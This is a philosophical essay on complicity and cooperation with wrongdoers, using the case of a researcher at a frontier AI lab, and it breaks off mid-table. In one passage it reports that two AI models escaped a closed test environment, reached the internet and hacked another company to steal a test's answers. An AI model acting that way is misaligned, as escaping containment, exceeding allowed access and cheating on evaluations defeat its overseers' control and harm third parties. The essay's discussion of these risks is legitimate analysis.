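# Is Working with People Whose Values One Rejects a Form of Collaborating with Wrongdoing?

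## What does it mean to accuse someone of collaborating with wrongdoing?

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly or negligently contributing to someone else's wrong. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery, and so is a friend who lends the robber a gun. Outside the courts, people usually accuse others of "collaboration", a word that got its hostile sense in the Second World War from those in occupied Europe who served the German authorities. People are accused of it for advising a government they despise, taking a job at a company they think is dangerous, or merely going to that company's parties.

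Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more narrowly than everyday speech does. In *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), it means one person's contribution to another's wrongdoing. People who commit a wrong together, like two robbers who hold up a bank, are more than complicit. Each is a principal wrongdoer (the person or organisation that commits the wrong, as opposed to those who help or associate with it) and bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no effect on the wrong fall short of complicity. Someone who pardons a wrong that is entirely in the past may be an example.

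### The accusation as an argument

Spelled out in the first person, the accusation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. These people do wrong.
2. I stand in a certain relation to them.
3. Anyone who stands in that relation to them shares in the wrong.
4. So I share in the wrong.

Accusers tend to argue hard that the conduct is wrong, take it as obvious that the accused dealt with the wrongdoer, and leave unspoken the premise that those dealings make the accused a party to the wrong. The accused can deny any one of these premises without disputing the others. Suppose a neighbour accuses a printer of collaborating with a chemical company that poisons a river. The printer can reply that the water is clean, or that she has never dealt with the company and the neighbour has confused it with another customer. Or she can accept both claims and reply that she only printed menus for the staff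 canteen, which hardly makes her a party to the poisoning, and water samples could not rebut that.

Anglo-American criminal law has much the same structure. As Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity*, complicity is a way of becoming liable for another person's crime, not a crime in itself. The accomplice's liability is derivative because it depends on that crime, but it also requires that the accomplice intentionally did something to aid or encourage it. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, a person answers for someone else because of a formal relationship, as a commander may for a subordinate, without having done anything wrong herself. An accusation of collaboration is derivative in the same way as complicity. If the supposed wrongdoer did no wrong, there is no responsibility to share, and if he did, the accuser still has to explain why the accused's relation to him makes her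 share responsibility for it.

In *Complicity as Political Rhetoric*, Paul Reynolds argues that the word "complicity" is too slippery to analyse and serves mainly as a tool of persuasion. He asks whether someone who votes Conservative for low taxes is complicit in the poverty that follows from spending cuts. The answer seems to depend on how much the voter ought to have known, and ultimately on which story an audience finds convincing. He is right that the word has blurred edges and that no definition will settle every case. But his example seems to me a good reason to divide the accusation into separate claims, because it covers too much for one word. One critic of the voter may be claiming that the cuts are wrong, another that a single vote contributes to them, and another that ignorance is no defence. Proving the first claim would not prove the other two. Reynolds himself concedes that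 the rhetoric needs analysis of who is responsible for what.

### Values, deeds and blame

The first premise is about what people do, but in a quarrel it easily becomes a claim about what they believe or want. Philosophers disagree about whether bad values are themselves a wrong. George Sher holds that purely private thoughts are never morally wrong, however badly they reflect on the thinker's character. Director (2022) disagrees in *The Sheriff in Our Minds*. One example is a man in Germany in 1933 who votes for Hitler out of hatred, knowing that his vote cannot change the result and that nobody will ever find out. Director thinks the man still does something wrong, on the principle that endorsing wrong ideas or wrong agents is itself wrong unless something defeats the objection.

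Neither view gives much support to the accusation when someone merely keeps company with people of bad values. If Sher is right, a man who holds hateful opinions but never acts on them has done nothing wrong, so his dinner guests have no wrongdoing to collaborate with. If Director is right, the man has done wrong by holding those opinions, but his guests did not contribute to that wrong by eating with him. Director's principle does allow a different charge, that the guests endorse his opinions by coming. That would be a wrong of their own, though whether coming to dinner amounts to an endorsement depends largely on what kind of dinner it is.

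A person can also do wrong without being to blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), most philosophers think blame is appropriate only if the person had enough control over the act, and many add that she must not have been innocently ignorant of its consequences. Coercion and manipulation can therefore excuse her. A bank teller who hands over the money under threat contributes to the robbery, but under the scheme in Lepora and Goodin's book, as described in the reading notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the teller is complicit but blameless.

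In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two defences that people often confuse. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies some or all responsibility for it. The printer who didn't know what the company's leaflets were for has an excuse. If she printed the plant's evacuation notices, knew whom she was working for and would do it again, she is offering a justification.

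People often justify an act while conceding that there was something to be said against it. Philosophers call an act a pro tanto wrong when there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. For example, paying a ransom rewards the kidnappers and may fund the next kidnapping, yet many people think a parent should pay. If they are right, the payment is not wrong all things considered, but the objection to it is still real and the parent may reasonably regret it.

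Mellema (2016), however, argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice must perform some contributing act and that performing one is always blameworthy, so proving complicity also proves blame. The teller and the parent are awkward cases for a rule this strict, unless their acts somehow don't count as contributions. It seems safer to hold that a person who contributes to a wrong has something to answer for but may have a good answer.

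### Keeping company, working together and taking direction

Accusers often describe the relation in the second premise loosely, since "working with" someone can mean several things. Associating with people means keeping company with them, as at a party or a dinner. Working alongside them means pursuing a shared task as independent parties, as two rival charities do when they run one relief convoy. Working for them means serving their plans under their direction. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, an employee is mostly a plan-taker rather than a plan-maker. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists several attitudes she might have toward the plan: she may eagerly adopt it as her own, accept it, or merely comply.

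Advising falls between working alongside someone and working for them. Charities running a joint convoy share a plan, while an adviser works on her client's plan. But she does not take orders from the client. She can say that the plan is bad, and the client can ignore her.

All these words describe who sets the task, not how much help anyone gives. A guest at a party might introduce the host to the investor who saves his company, while an employee might spend a year on a project that the company then scraps. Consorting and condoning may involve no help at all. Consorting is keeping company with a wrongdoer without contributing to the wrong, and condoning is overlooking or forgiving a wrong in a way that treats it as acceptable. Either may deserve criticism, but it is complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense only if it has, or could have, some effect on the wrong.

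### A researcher and a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The term has no official definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also includes Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. These companies do both capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, and safety research, which is meant to make them less dangerous.

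Some AI lab employees think their own work may do grave harm. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and could then become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The letter also expresses hope for a dramatically better future, and it does not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if needed. A count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

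The letter followed the disclosure that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he felt the breach "viscerally". The breach led OpenAI to pause its model training.

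Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, describes the danger more starkly than the letter does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future, and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still took the job, believing that Anthropic probably does more good than harm and that, even if it does not, his own work there might. The first belief bears on whether the company does wrong, while the second could be either a reason to deny that an employee shares in the wrong or a justification for sharing in it.

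Others who fear the same outcome draw the opposite conclusion about such jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post by one critic of the labs, argues that no major lab can notice that its safety efforts are failing and then stop, and that people who join one will probably fail to do so too. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a movement divided over whether to help the least irresponsible labs or to treat support for any of them as forbidden, even when it would do some good. Someone ran a Twitter poll on whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as your average coworker.

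*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* makes the bluntest version of the accusation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) It argues that if the industry recklessly puts everyone's children at risk, then the people working on AGI are "reckless and evil and wrong", and that nobody will take critics seriously if they shrink from ostracising and punishing these workers. Besides concluding that lab workers share in a wrong, the plea condemns their character and demands sanctions, and both of these steps need arguments of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a blameworthy person can be blamed too much, or blamed by critics who are involved in the same wrong and poorly placed to complain. The plea is right, though, that onlookers will wonder whether someone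 is sincere if she calls a company a threat to every living person and then accepts its hospitality.

To see where the accusation might begin to hold, it helps to let one person go further in by degrees. A researcher thinks that a frontier AI lab endangers the public. She then

1. goes to its party;
2. shares a panel with its staff;
3. reviews its safety plan;
4. joins its safety team;
5. joins the team that makes its models stronger.

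Her opinion of the company stays the same throughout, so she cannot claim she was unaware of the danger. But her opinion may be mistaken. If the company does no wrong, there is no wrongdoing for her to share in, and the most anyone could accuse her of is acting against her own conscience.

Her relation to the company differs in each case. At the party she associates with its staff, on the panel she works alongside them for an hour or so, and as a reviewer she advises the company. On either the safety team or the capabilities team, she works for it. Moving from the first team to the second changes what her work is for, but not who employs her. An accuser who objects to both jobs equally must think either that nobody should work for such a company in any role, or that safety research strengthens it about as much as capabilities research does.

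## Is it wrong to cooperate with people because their values differ sharply?

Some people would object to the researcher's panel appearance whatever the company did, because they find its staff's values monstrous. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a short story about this reaction, "Working With Monsters" (2021), for the discussion site LessWrong. The narrator wakes in a ruined city after eighty years of frozen sleep. Two survivors, Red and Judge, explain that a "scissor statement" destroyed the old world. The term comes from an earlier story by the blogger Scott Alexander and means a claim so divisive that each side finds its own answer obvious and thinks only a monster could give the other one. Red and Judge ask the narrator the divisive question, and the narrator immediately answers "blue." Judge gives the same answer, but Red says "green." The narrator is disgusted with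 Red, and then with Judge for tolerating him. Red and Judge still disagree as strongly as anyone, but they work together because both would be worse off fighting.

Wentworth never says what question divides the blues and the greens. Both sides feel equally certain, so neither can treat its certainty as proof that it is right. A commenter on LessWrong, p s carter, replied that people who doubt their judgement should improve it, as someone unsure about the wiring in her house would open a textbook. That is sensible advice, but moral mistakes are seldom as easy to notice as bad wiring, which eventually gives its owner a shock.

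### Disgust and the search for a deal

In the comments under the story, Wentworth argues that zero-sum conflicts, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, are extremely rare in real life. Even mortal enemies usually want to avoid some of the same outcomes, as two nuclear powers both want to avoid a nuclear war. He concludes that some agreement would almost always leave both sides better off. He adds that the gains have to be real, and that a deal is no good if the enemy is likely to break it.

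Wentworth also thinks people miss these deals because working with a monster disgusts them, so they seize on the first respectable reason not to, usually that the monster would cheat. They don't check whether the monster has cheated before, whether he would gain by cheating, or whether they could arrange the deal so that he wouldn't. Wentworth calls this motivated stopping, and he thinks people use worries about their reputation in the same way.

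He gives no data for this, and disgust is sometimes a response to real warning signs. People may also have the opposite bias, since the offer of a large salary gives someone a motive to stop looking for objections to working for a company. But neither bias is a reason to skip the checks, and a person who runs them and still expects the other side to cheat has a much better reason to refuse than disgust alone.

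### Three rivals who hate one another

Wentworth's most general argument concerns conflicts with three or more sides. Suppose that whatever is better for A is worse for both B and C. Whenever A prefers one outcome to another, B and C both have the reverse preference, so they agree with each other. Three rivals therefore cannot all be perfect opposites of one another.

Imagine three factions in a civil war, with invented figures for each faction's percentage chance of ending up in power:

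| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight one another | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B and C ally against A | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| B and C ally, then C turns on B | 30 | 10 | 60 |

If the alliance holds, B and C each raise their chances of ruling from 20% to 35%, and neither has to like the other. Because both chances rise equally, B gains nothing if B thinks C's rule would be worse than A's by as much as B's own rule would be better than A's. If B thinks C's rule would be worse still, B should stay out. So B can hate C and still have reason to cooperate, provided B does not hate C very much more than A. Past that point, the argument's starting assumption that a gain for A is a loss for B no longer holds.

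The last row shows a different problem. When C turns on B, both A and B end up worse off than if all three had fought, so they would have done better to combine against C. Wentworth's argument guarantees that some pair of rivals will share an interest, but it doesn't show which pair or how long the interest will last. When three factions divide a fixed prize and any two can outvote the third, the one left out can always tempt one of the partners away by offering a better share.

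### When the ally grows stronger

p s carter's most forceful objection was that an ally who wants to destroy you will undermine you during the alliance and use whatever strength it has gained against you afterwards. The commenter drew this lesson from *Homage to Catalonia*, George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which someone had recommended as a cure for being too careful about one's allies. The anarchists joined the Stalinists against Franco because they could not fight both. The Stalinists then used the need for unity to make the anarchists give up the worker-run factories and local governments they had been fighting for, and Franco won anyway. Another example was the American decision to fund religious groups against communists in the Middle East.

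Wentworth replied that this assumes what it needs to prove, that any gain in an enemy's power is a loss for you. The anarchists may have preferred the communists to the fascists. If they had no hope of beating both, the alliance could have been their best option even though it ended in defeat. He also pointed out that an untrustworthy partner does not make a conflict zero-sum. There may still be gains to share, but enforcing the deal will take effort, which clever arrangements can often reduce. His critic answered that real wars lack the clear rules of small games, which makes subversion harder to spot, and that anarchists who help choose a king have already given up on anarchy.

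The objection is stronger than Wentworth allows, because it does not depend on the conflict being zero-sum. B can lose badly from one particular alliance with C even if some other deal would have benefited both. But he is right that the answer then depends on how likely betrayal is and how much B would lose from it. In the table, B gains 15 points if the alliance holds and loses 10 if C betrays it. The alliance is worth joining if the chance of betrayal is below 15/(15 + 10), or 60%. If betrayal would destroy B, so that it lost all 20 points, the limit falls to about 43%. If B instead gives its help in stages and keeps its own weapons, so that it would lose only 2 points, the limit rises to about 88%.

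Anyone considering a deal with an enemy should therefore ask what it would let him do that he cannot do now. She should also ask whether he would profit from breaking the agreement, how soon she would notice a breach, and whether she could still withdraw. Two enemies bailing out the same lifeboat face little risk in any of these respects, whereas weapons given to a hostile army may outlast the alliance by decades. Similarly, a critic who exchanges reports of dangerous model behaviour with a frontier AI lab gives the lab less to use against her than a critic who helps it build a stronger model.

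Enforcement does not answer every version of the objection. p s carter also asked about working with a serial killer who survives because of the help and kills again. He might keep every promise he made to his partner, but the harm falls on somebody else, and a payoff table that covers only the people making the deal omits that person. The partner's mistake is contributing to a killing, which is far more serious than working with someone whose values she rejects.

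### Trading across moral views

Differences in values can also make a deal possible. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges that leave each party thinking the world is morally better, or that they have met their obligations more fully. In his main example, one person thinks it is wrong to eat meat, and another thinks that people in rich countries should do much more for the global poor. The second agrees to give up meat if the first gives money to a charity that fights poverty. Because they rank the two causes differently, each can make a modest sacrifice for the cause that matters less to them and gain more for the one that matters most.

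Ord points out that each party to such a trade has to trust that the other will do as promised and would not have done it anyway. The second condition is harder to check, since the meat-eater may have been about to turn vegetarian for his health. Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, if people took up objectionable habits in the hope of being paid to stop.

The vegetarian in Ord's example does nothing she considers wrong. At worst, she thinks, she spends money on the less important of two good causes. It would be different if she agreed to eat meat on Sundays in return for three friends giving it up altogether. She might calculate that fewer animals would suffer and still think she must not eat them herself. Deontological bars are rules against certain acts that hold even when breaking them would do more good. A person who believes in them can accept the first trade and refuse the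 second. Her refusal does not depend on how far her values differ from her friends'.

Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes a similar case for groups competing for power. He imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence: deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. The winner will decide which goal prevails. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

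But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove much of the suffering while sparing what the ecologists value most. If each side thinks this compromise is 60% as good as total victory, both get a guaranteed 60 instead of an expected 50. The gain depends on exactly what each side wants. If the ecologists had cared about every insect equally, the welfarists would have had much less to offer them.

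The split also depends on power. A side with an 80% chance of winning would turn down a deal worth 60 to it. Tomasik accepts that such bargains favour the strong, even if this conflicts with people's sense of fairness, and sees no way around it. A compromise can therefore be unfair even when both sides prefer it to a fight. Tomasik would not compromise too early on behalf of a small movement that he expects to grow, just as the founders of a promising start-up might hold out for a better price. Holding out can backfire, though. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

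Some parties would rationally refuse any compromise. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter in the universe, getting half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of M²/2, so the agent would do better to gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A more familiar difficulty is that people who hold something sacred tend to become less willing to give it up when offered money for it, though they may trade it for a concession on something the other side holds sacred.

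Tomasik is also puzzled that people do not compromise more often. In 2008, Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this, and he offers several possible reasons. Each side may overrate how much its own money achieves. The less effective side may not want to admit that its money achieves less than its opponent's. Donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing the law. In that case, a seemingly principled refusal to deal with opponents may be closer to a display of loyalty.

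Tomasik addresses the problem of cheating by drawing on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. When the same players met repeatedly, the successful strategies never cheated first but did retaliate. Groups that expect to deal with each other again can therefore keep each other honest without a court. Tomasik concedes that a race to control the first artificial general intelligence is closer to a game played once. The rivals would have many smaller dealings along the way, but whoever lost the last round would have no chance to retaliate.

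### Cooperation as a good in itself

Wentworth, Ord and Tomasik all defend cooperation because of its results. The philosopher Alexander Pruss counts cooperation itself as valuable. Suppose two neighbours who each think the other's religion is harmful rebuild a flood wall together. If they had hired a contractor, they would have had the same wall but lost whatever is good about building it together. If that good is real, refusing to work with people loses something valuable even when the job gets done without them.

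But the value of cooperation cannot be great enough to justify a bad project. Two burglars who work well together deserve no credit for it, and their victims are no better off. Cooperating gives the neighbours another reason to build the wall, but whether they should build it still depends on what the wall is for.

### Rotten compromises

Some bargains look bad even when both parties gain and keep their word. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method, but they and the company settle on a law that allows it only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The campaigners spare many robots and the company keeps the method's most valuable uses, but the robots that still suffer never agreed to the deal.

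In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that we should refuse rotten compromises whatever the consequences. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat human beings as human. He generally favours compromise, especially for the sake of peace, and would weigh most agreements case by case.

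Margalit's main example is the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, in the hope of avoiding war. He considers the agreement rotten because it was made with Hitler, not because it gave up territory for peace. He regards Hitler's regime as radical evil, an attack on morality itself, because it rejected the idea of a shared humanity. He defends the later alliance with Stalin against Hitler, even though he thinks Stalin's rule was also terribly evil.

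It is hard to find a reading of Margalit's definition that rules out Munich but allows the alliance with Stalin. If an agreement "maintains" a regime only when the parties aim to keep it going, Munich seems to be allowed, because Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wanted peace and not Nazi rule. If it is enough that the parties could foresee this effect, the alliance seems to be ruled out, because British and American supplies helped Stalin's state survive. Margalit can still separate the two cases by the kind of evil involved. But that makes the partner's beliefs decisive again, and a prisoner in one of Stalin's camps might not see why it should matter that the guards professed to believe in humanity. The more natural defence of the alliance is that the alternative was worse, but anyone who accepts that defence is weighing consequences, which Margalit's rule was supposed to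 forbid.

Munich was a bad agreement on more ordinary grounds too. It gave Hitler Czechoslovakia's border fortifications in exchange for little more than a promise, which he broke within six months by occupying Prague. The Czechoslovak government, whose land was being given away, had no seat at the conference. These objections don't depend on what Hitler believed, and they would count just as much against a deal with someone whose values were more agreeable.

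## What makes a person complicit in someone else's wrong?

Margalit judges a bargain by the regime it keeps in power. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), instead ask whether an individual's act contributed to the wrong and what she knew when she acted. Hugo Slim, in his review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, retells the incident that prompted the book. After a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes. Her answer may have spared someone an infection or a pregnancy, but she wondered whether it made her complicit in the rape.

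### Bystanders, helpers and partners

Lepora and Goodin divide the people around a wrongdoer into co-principals, who commit the wrong; complicit contributors, who contribute to it; and non-contributors, who have no effect on it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists the terms in each class. The invented examples below concern a used-car dealer who winds back odometers and sells old cars as nearly new.

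| Class | Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contributor | Connivance | Tacitly letting the wrong pass | The bookkeeper notices two mileages for one car and keeps quiet |
| | Condoning | Forgiving it | The dealer's brother finds out later and tells him not to worry |
| | Consorting | Keeping company with the wrongdoer | Friends play cards with him on Thursdays |
| | Contiguity | Being physically close | A florist rents the shop next door |
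| Complicit contributor | Collaboration | Following the wrongdoer's plan | A cleaner replaces worn pedals on his orders, so that the low mileage looks believable |
| | Complicity simpliciter | Any other knowing contribution | A shop sells him the winding-back device, knowing what it is for |
| Co-principal | Full joint wrongdoing | Same plan, same acts | Two partners sit opposite the buyer and tell the same lie |
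| | Co-operation | Same plan, different acts | One partner winds back the odometer and the other sells the car |
| | Conspiracy | Making the plan together | A partner helps to plan the fraud, then drops out |
| | Collusion | Planning together in secret | Two dealers who pose as rivals secretly agree to vouch for each other's cars |

Connivance, condoning, consorting and contiguity become complicity once they contribute to the wrong. The bookkeeper's silence changes nothing if the dealer neither knows nor cares that she has noticed, but if he sells another doctored car because he can count on her silence, she has contributed to that sale. The brother's forgiveness can also contribute while the fraud is still going on, and so can the card games, if a buyer trusts the dealer because of his respectable friends.

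Co-principals include some people whom most of us would call accomplices. A getaway driver and a lookout share the robbers' plan and carry out part of it, so on this scheme both are co-operators and are responsible for the whole robbery. (Catholic moral theology uses "cooperation" more broadly, to cover both formal cooperators, who share the wrongful intention, and material cooperators, who help without sharing it.) One person can also have different roles in different wrongs. The partner who drops out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the fraud that follows.

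Helping to cause a wrong is harder to distinguish from committing it in technical work. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to the harm that others later do with it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people count as co-principals. Those two cases are easy to tell apart, but an engineer who answers the regime's support calls and fixes faults would be much harder to classify.

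### How little it takes

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin set a low minimum for complicity. The person must have contributed to the wrong, and her contribution must have been neither accidental nor involuntary. She must also have known, or be at fault for not knowing, both that her act could contribute and that the other person's act was wrong. She is at fault for not knowing only if she could have found out and should have taken the trouble.

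A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to succeed. In one of the book's examples, which Soyo_Kim (2025) quotes in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, a woman drugs her husband so that he sleeps while she sees her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. He has no interest in the affair and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He is still complicit in drugging the husband.

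A helper can be complicit without joining in. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without becoming a Scout. According to Lepora and Goodin, a person participates in a project from inside it but can contribute from outside.

Courts have disagreed about whether knowledge is enough. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) reports that English law required only that the helper know his act would tend to assist the crime, while the dominant American rule required him to want to assist it, as Judge Learned Hand had held in 1938. The doctor might well escape liability under the American rule. But a court can imprison someone it finds complicit, whereas Lepora and Goodin conclude only that such a person has "a case to answer", and he may have a good answer. Slim thinks Lepora and Goodin set the bar low so that people will notice their involvement before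 it becomes hard to reverse.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats the bank teller under threat as complicit but blameless. That fits awkwardly with this threshold, because a person must act voluntarily to be complicit at all. Whether she counts as complicit matters little, though, since she bears no blame either way.

A more serious worry is that nearly everyone would have to answer a charge of complicity. The grocer who sells the car dealer his lunch helps him commit fraud that afternoon. Lepora and Goodin can exclude the grocer, because they count a contribution only if it would be necessary to the wrong in some "suitably nearby" possible situation, and a dealer who couldn't buy lunch there would buy it across the road. But this reply depends heavily on which situations count as "suitably nearby".

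### Does the help have to make a difference?

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that a wrong can come into the world through someone only if that person makes a difference to it. He reaches this view by puzzling over Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a simple, courageous man may have to let the lie come into the world but need not let it come through him. Principals make a difference directly, and accomplices make theirs through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but as an accomplice. The hitman is the killer, because nobody can kill through another killer.

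Bazargan-Forward agrees that the payer caused the death and doubts that the rest matters morally. If one person pays another to tell a lie, only the second has lied, but the first intentionally brought the lie about, which seems about as bad. On this view, many supposed cases of complicity are ordinary cases of causing harm through someone else, and a separate idea of complicity is needed only for people whose help made no difference.

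Suppose a woman lends tools to a burglar who uses them, but who could easily have broken in without them and would have done so. Gardner argues that her help replaced a burglary to which she would not have contributed with one to which she did, and that she can't simply subtract one from the other. She may appeal to the burglary she averted only if averting it was her reason for lending the tools. He gives the same answer to the arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would have made the sale.

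Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, thinks complicity depends on "participatory intention", the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing together, rather than on causation. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which set off a firestorm and killed tens of thousands of people. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), a chapter of a book first printed in 2000, Kutz nevertheless holds every one of them accountable for the firestorm, because each intentionally took part in the raid.

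That doesn't make each airman guilty of tens of thousands of killings. A post on Peter Levine's blog, *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide but that they, unlike someone at home in Iowa, have a lasting moral tie to the firestorm. They should regret it and examine their own part in it, and perhaps actively support peace with Germany afterwards. Something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't affected the number of deaths.

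Kutz and Gardner disagree about whether someone can be complicit by giving help that turns out to make no difference. In an example from *Causeless complicity*, a friend gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first one breaks. Suppose the first set doesn't break, and having the spare doesn't make the burglar any bolder. Gardner thinks the friend has tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but is not complicity, just as a failed attempt at murder is not murder. Kutz considers the friend an accomplice because the tools might have been needed, and he thinks help that might make a difference is enough. The law is also divided. Under the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, an attempt to aid a crime counts as complicity, while Gardner reads English law as requiring that the help actually contribute to the crime.

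Lepora and Goodin agree with Kutz about the spare tools, but for a different reason. They think morality has to guide people before they act, so it must judge a contribution by what it could be expected to do. A back-up assassin who never has to fire was still potentially essential, because she would have been needed if the first gun had jammed. This seems right about the friend's conduct, which was just as bad whether or not the first crowbar held. But Gardner is right that the friend contributed nothing to the householder's loss. She can claim the cost of her broken door from the person whose tools broke it, but it is hard to see what claim she has against the friend, whose crowbar stayed in the bag.

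After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the US Justice and Defense Departments wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not protect large groups of detainees. Kutz wanted to explain why these lawyers were accomplices to abuses that, in many cases, would probably have happened without their approval. On Gardner's view, most of them can count as accomplices, because a memo that makes a policy easier to carry out contributes to it even if the policy would have gone ahead anyway. But a lawyer who wrote a memo after the interrogation it excused can be an accomplice only to later interrogations. Kutz thinks there may be a limited case for holding that lawyer liable for the earlier one too.

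Each view handles some cases badly. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin and raises far more than she needs, so one donor's money is never spent. Kutz's account seems to handle this case better, because the donor clearly took part in the scheme even though it is hard to say what he caused. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and distracts a passing patrol car. The robbers never learn that she exists. She has helped them, and the law would treat her as an accomplice, but she and the robbers are hardly acting together.

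The shop that sells the odometer device is a clearer problem for Kutz. The owner knows what the dealer will do but doesn't care whether it works, so he doesn't intend to take part in a fraud. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participation with contribution. The distinction matters here because, if participation were the only test, anyone who sells to every customer and asks no questions would not count as complicit. But Kutz's test is the stricter one for people inside a large organisation, because an employee who signs up to the organisation's project can't excuse herself by pointing out how many others work there.

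Gardner adds in a footnote that associating with wrongdoers might itself be wrong, but the guest would then be committing a separate wrong rather than sharing in his host's.

### How much blame?

Chapter 6 of *On Complicity and Compromise* makes the "pro tanto blameworthiness" of an act of complicity depend on four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the helper is for her own act, how much that act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula in symbols:

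CB = (RF\*BF\*CF) + (RF\*SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP the shared purpose. RF depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing to the act and knew that the act was wrong. Because RF multiplies both terms, a helper with no responsibility gets no blame, however much she helped. A helper who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame through the first term, which does not include SP.

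BF measures how bad the wrong is, not how guilty the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with Sam, who forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Pulling the trigger is worse than inducing someone to pull it, but Sam is more to blame than Jim because only Jim acts under duress. If a helper's blame were a share of the principal's, Sam would bear very little, because Jim himself bears so little.

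CF is the most complicated factor. Part of it is centrality, the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen in which the helper's act is necessary, weighted by probability. Suppose the first assassin has an 80% chance of killing the target, and there is a further 10% chance that his gun jams and the back-up does it. The total chance of a killing is 90%, and the back-up is necessary in 10 of those 90 percentage points, so his centrality is about 11%. A contribution also counts for more if few further choices stand between it and the wrong, or if nobody can undo it. Publishing a dangerous design on the internet might weigh heavily even if nobody misuses it for years, because nobody can undo the publication.

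The helper's part in the plan matters too. A scientist who helps draw up the plan for a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay are both complicit, but the planner contributes in a way the other does not. People who adopt a plan as their own adjust what they do to make it work, while those who merely accept it do exactly what it requires, even when they can see it will fail.

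The researcher who thinks a frontier AI lab endangers the public can serve as a test, assuming she is right and the wrong scores 100. She knows the danger and nobody is forcing her, so RF is 1 throughout. If she only goes to the party and helps nobody by going, she contributes nothing and is not complicit. The table compares two later steps, using invented figures.

| Step | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
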